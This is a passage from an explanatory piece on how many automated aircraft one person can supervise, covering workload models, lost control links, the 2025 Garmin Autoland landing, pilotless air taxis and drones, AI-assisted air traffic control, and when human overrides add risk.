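Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate the number in 2003, for people controlling robots. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it once it does need attention. Then:

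number supervised = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an aircraft can fly for 10 minutes without attention and then needs 2 minutes of it, one person can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 aircraft. While the first flies on its own, the person spends 2 minutes on each of the other five, then returns to the first as its 10 minutes end.

Each aircraft needs 2 minutes of the operator's time out of every 12, so six aircraft keep the operator busy all the time. Even a short break makes the operator late for the next aircraft.

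Experiments suggest that performance drops well before that. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants' awareness of the situation and three measures of their performance were significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain concluded in 2007 that performance drops when people are busy more than about 70% of the time. By that rule, the operator in the example should have four aircraft rather than six, because four take up 67% of the time.

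The formula also omits the time an aircraft spends waiting because its operator is busy with another one, is working out what is going on, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell reported that adding these delays to a model cut the predicted number of uncrewed aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67%, which would reduce six aircraft to two. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that an aircraft needed help. Even when the aircraft were automated enough that the operator only handled exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

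These were military simulations with older displays, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a fleet of cargo aircraft. But even with better displays, the operator on call for a Level 3A system has to work out what an unfamiliar aircraft is doing every time an alert arrives.

### When the alerts arrive together

The formula treats requests for help as if they came in turn. Even independent aircraft don't behave that way. If each of the other five aircraft asks for help at random, once every 10 minutes on average, the chance that at least one does so during a 2-minute interaction is:

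1 − e^(−5 × 2/10) ≈ 0.63

More reliable aircraft reduce the chance, to about 1.7% if each needs help only once in 10 hours. But the formula then gives 600 ÷ 2 + 1 = 301 aircraft per person, and an operator supervising anywhere near that many faces a different problem.

Weather can cause many aircraft to need help at the same moment. If a thunderstorm closes an airport and 50 of the 301 aircraft need a decision, at 2 minutes each, the last one waits 98 minutes before the operator looks at it. Even with only six aircraft and a limit of five minutes to resolve each alert, the operator resolves two in time and is late for the other four. Average workload is almost useless for predicting these delays. An airline has to base staffing on the largest group of aircraft that one event could affect and on how long each can safely wait.

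A lost data link is a different problem, because hiring more operators doesn't fix it. The aircraft may still be flying well, but the operator can't see its condition or send it commands. Sharma and Pursiainen infer from recent international standards that high autonomy in critical infrastructure is acceptable only if people can still monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. A lost link removes all three abilities, so an aircraft approved at Level 3A is in effect at Level 3B until the link returns.

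Engineers decide in advance what the aircraft will do if it loses its control link. It might continue to its destination, return, circle or land. None of these is always right. Returning, for example, is a poor choice if the storm that broke the link is behind the aircraft. Controllers also need to know the plan so they can keep other traffic out of the way, because nobody can redirect the aircraft.

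The plan can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test in Maryland. It should have returned to base by itself, but a software fault prevented this, and it flew about 23 miles into the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

Link failures matter most when they coincide with errors. In the earlier Level 3A example, the landing aid alerted the operator to 95% of its dangerous errors and the operator failed to deal with 10% of the alerts, so 14.5% of errors got through. If the link is down 1% of the time, that rises only to about 15.4%. But suppose heavy rain causes most of the aid's errors and also cuts the link in 30% of those cases. The share that gets through is then:

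0.05 + 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.40

The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) describes an air taxi whose communications have deteriorated when a thunderstorm blocks its route over a city and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The article proposes that regulators decide in advance which decisions a machine may make, which a person must confirm, and which a machine may make alone in an emergency, with people reviewing them afterwards. The decisions that a person must confirm also need a rule for what happens when nobody can confirm them.

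### Garmin Autoland lands an aircraft with its pilots awake

In the first emergency landing by Garmin Autoland, the human role differed from the one the designers had assumed. Autoland takes over a light aircraft or small jet when the pilot can't fly, chooses an airport, talks on the radio, lands and shuts down the engines. It is conventional automation, so it has no AI level. According to the news publication The Air Current, Autoland was directly inspired by the 1999 crash of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart. The jet's pilots had stopped responding nearly four hours before the crash, after the cabin lost pressure.

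On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. An automatic descent began, Autoland engaged, and the aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" while flying to an airport near Denver, where it landed safely. But the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They could have cancelled Autoland at any time and chose to leave it on.

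In AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025), the operator explained that the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, that they didn't know why the pressure had failed, and that the system is all-or-nothing. The pilots monitored the system and, the operator told The Air Current, were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

That choice may well have been sensible, but the reasoning behind Autoland's approval did not cover it. Garmin and the FAA had assumed that nobody on board could fly the aircraft, so the alternative to Autoland was probably a fatal crash, and the system could be less reliable than an airliner's automatic landing system. Neither has published which requirements the FAA relaxed.

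An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether the crew is actually incapacitated. A landing system that crashes once in 100 landings would save nearly everyone if the aircraft would almost certainly crash without it. But if the crew is conscious and would crash in only one such emergency in 1,000, leaving the system in control makes a crash ten times as likely.

The pilots could do little except cancel the system. One was recorded saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. The flight manual supplement didn't mention that Autoland isn't programmed to go around, which a pilot watching the approach would want to know. The Air Current couldn't establish whether any operator trains its pilots to supervise the system. The crew had full authority but limited information, and The Air Current thinks people would almost certainly have blamed them if the landing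 had gone badly.

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation as of October 2026. One success in one attempt is, alone, compatible with a success rate as low as 5% at 95% confidence. Nearly all the evidence that Autoland works comes from Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis.

### Pilotless passengers, cargo and drones

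Other designs plan for a person who is absent, or at least not on board. They differ in how much that person can do.

| System | Person responsible during the flight | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland | The pilot on board, if conscious | Cancel it and fly by hand |
| Reliable Robotics' planned uncrewed Cessna Caravan | A remote pilot in command | Monitor the aircraft and command changes |
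| Wisk's four-seat air taxi, as unveiled in 2022 | A supervisor on the ground who covers several aircraft | Monitor and intervene, but not fly by hand |
| EHang's two-seat EH216-S | Staff in a ground control centre | Monitor preset routes and intervene remotely |
| Drones under the FAA's August 2025 proposal for flights beyond visual line of sight | A flight coordinator working for the operator | Give simple commands, without manual steering |

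Reliable Robotics is keeping the present legal roles as far as it can. Its autopilot covers every phase of flight, including taxiing, and at first a pilot on board will use it. When the aircraft flies uncrewed, the pilot in command moves to the ground but remains responsible and accountable. The system is for normal use, so the company can't rely on Garmin's argument about emergencies. It has to meet the safety requirements for small aeroplanes as well as the existing standards for automatic landing. Brandon Suarez, a vice president at the company, told The Air Current that it is also asking what information and capabilities a person needs before anyone can hold them accountable for a flight.

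China's aviation authority approved the design of the EH216-S, a pilotless air taxi, in October 2023 and issued the first operating certificates for commercial passenger flights in March 2025. Passengers have no flight controls, so nobody on board can correct an error. This lack of onboard control is easier to defend on short preset routes, because people can survey the route and choose emergency landing sites before the first flight. An air taxi that picks its own route over a city loses some of that protection.

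The FAA's 2025 drone proposal goes further in moving responsibility from the person to the organisation. It would replace the individual pilot with an operations supervisor, who has overall responsibility, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights. This is reasonable for a small drone over farmland, where a failure may destroy only the drone. It is harder to justify for a heavier drone above a crowd, where a failure could injure people and the coordinator might be no more able to intervene.

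### Traffic control at machine speed

In air traffic control, an AI system could issue instructions faster than a controller can check them. If checking one instruction takes 30 seconds, a controller who does nothing else can check 120 an hour. If the system issues 200 an hour, at least 80 go unchecked, even if procedures require every instruction to be checked.

In 2021, the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter started Project Bluebird to build a digital copy of UK airspace and AI agents that control traffic in it alongside people. Engineers can use such a copy to replay a day's traffic thousands of times and compare an agent's instructions with what controllers did. An agent can differ from the controllers without being wrong, since there is usually more than one safe way to separate two aircraft.

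Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, has worked towards automating routine control through its ARGOS project. Researchers from Delft have studied how to divide the flights in a sector so that automation handles the simple ones and the controller handles the rest. This spares the controller from reviewing every instruction. But when a flight from one group conflicts with a flight from the other, it must be clear which aircraft will move and whether the controller or the automation will move it.

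Experiments give reason to doubt that controllers could oversee traffic just by watching it. In a 2001 simulation led by Scott Galster, controllers monitored aircraft that were keeping themselves apart. They had much more trouble detecting conflicts when there were about 17 aircraft than when there were about 11. The same year, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman found that controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored traffic than when they controlled it.

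A controller who notices a failure at once may still be unable to take over. Suppose automation lets a sector handle 30 aircraft, and a controller can manage 15 unaided. If the system stops, the controller has to separate twice as many aircraft as they can manage, with little idea of what the system had planned. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so in a minute spent getting oriented, they cover three times the usual five-mile separation.

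The provider could limit the sector to 15 aircraft, but then automation adds no capacity, which is one of the main reasons to buy it. Otherwise, the provider needs a second, independent system that keeps the aircraft apart for long enough to move the excess traffic elsewhere. The controller would then have time to think while deciding which flights to hold or reroute over the next half hour.

### When a person's override adds risk

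Garmin wanted to keep people out of the way because it worried that frantic passengers would interfere with the controls. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation autonomy, argues in The Air Current that automating every task needed for a function is generally safer because it reduces or removes errors in the interaction between person and machine. Digital engine control already works this way. When tasks are divided between pilot and machine, the pilot can give the right command in the wrong mode, which was the likely cause of an Airbus crash that killed 87 people in France in 1992.

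An override can also become harmful if the AI improves and the override stays the same. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors in a million landings that would each cause an accident, and a remote operator corrects nine of them. The operator also takes over needlessly 100 times, and five of those takeovers cause accidents, so the override still prevents more accidents than it causes. If a better version of the AI makes only one such error in a million landings and the operator behaves as before, the override prevents about one accident and still causes five.

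Pilots' associations reject the conclusion that people should have a smaller role. IFALPA and its European partner argue that AI should only present options to a pilot, "never a fixed outcome", and should show how it selected them, which would rule out Level 3.

Their best reply to the calculation is that nobody knows its most important number, the AI's error rate. The estimate comes from tests, which include only situations that somebody imagined. On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 just after it left New York. The crew had about three and a half minutes, and the engine checklist was written for a failure at high altitude. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived.

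A defender of automation can cite the same flight. In later simulations, some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway, but an attempt that included a 35-second delay for human reaction failed. A machine might have turned back at once. Once no runway was in reach, though, it would have landed on the river only if a designer had considered the river as a place to land.

The Hudson crew were also on board and already flying the aircraft. An on-call operator who was responsible for five other aircraft and hadn't looked at this one's display for an hour would have spent much of those three and a half minutes finding out what was wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that people are better than machines at interpreting new situations, but add that stress and too much information worsen their judgement. They would let automation act alone where people are physically too slow, and have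 people set the goals and limits in a crisis.

People have used that kind of authority well in aviation. On 11 September 2001, FAA managers ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land. Nobody had planned for such an order, yet controllers and pilots landed about 4,500 aircraft within hours. For the same order to work with a pilotless fleet, the aircraft would need a command to land at the nearest suitable place, enough places to land, and a way to receive the command when the usual link is down. Designers would have to provide for all of this before anyone knew why it might be needed.
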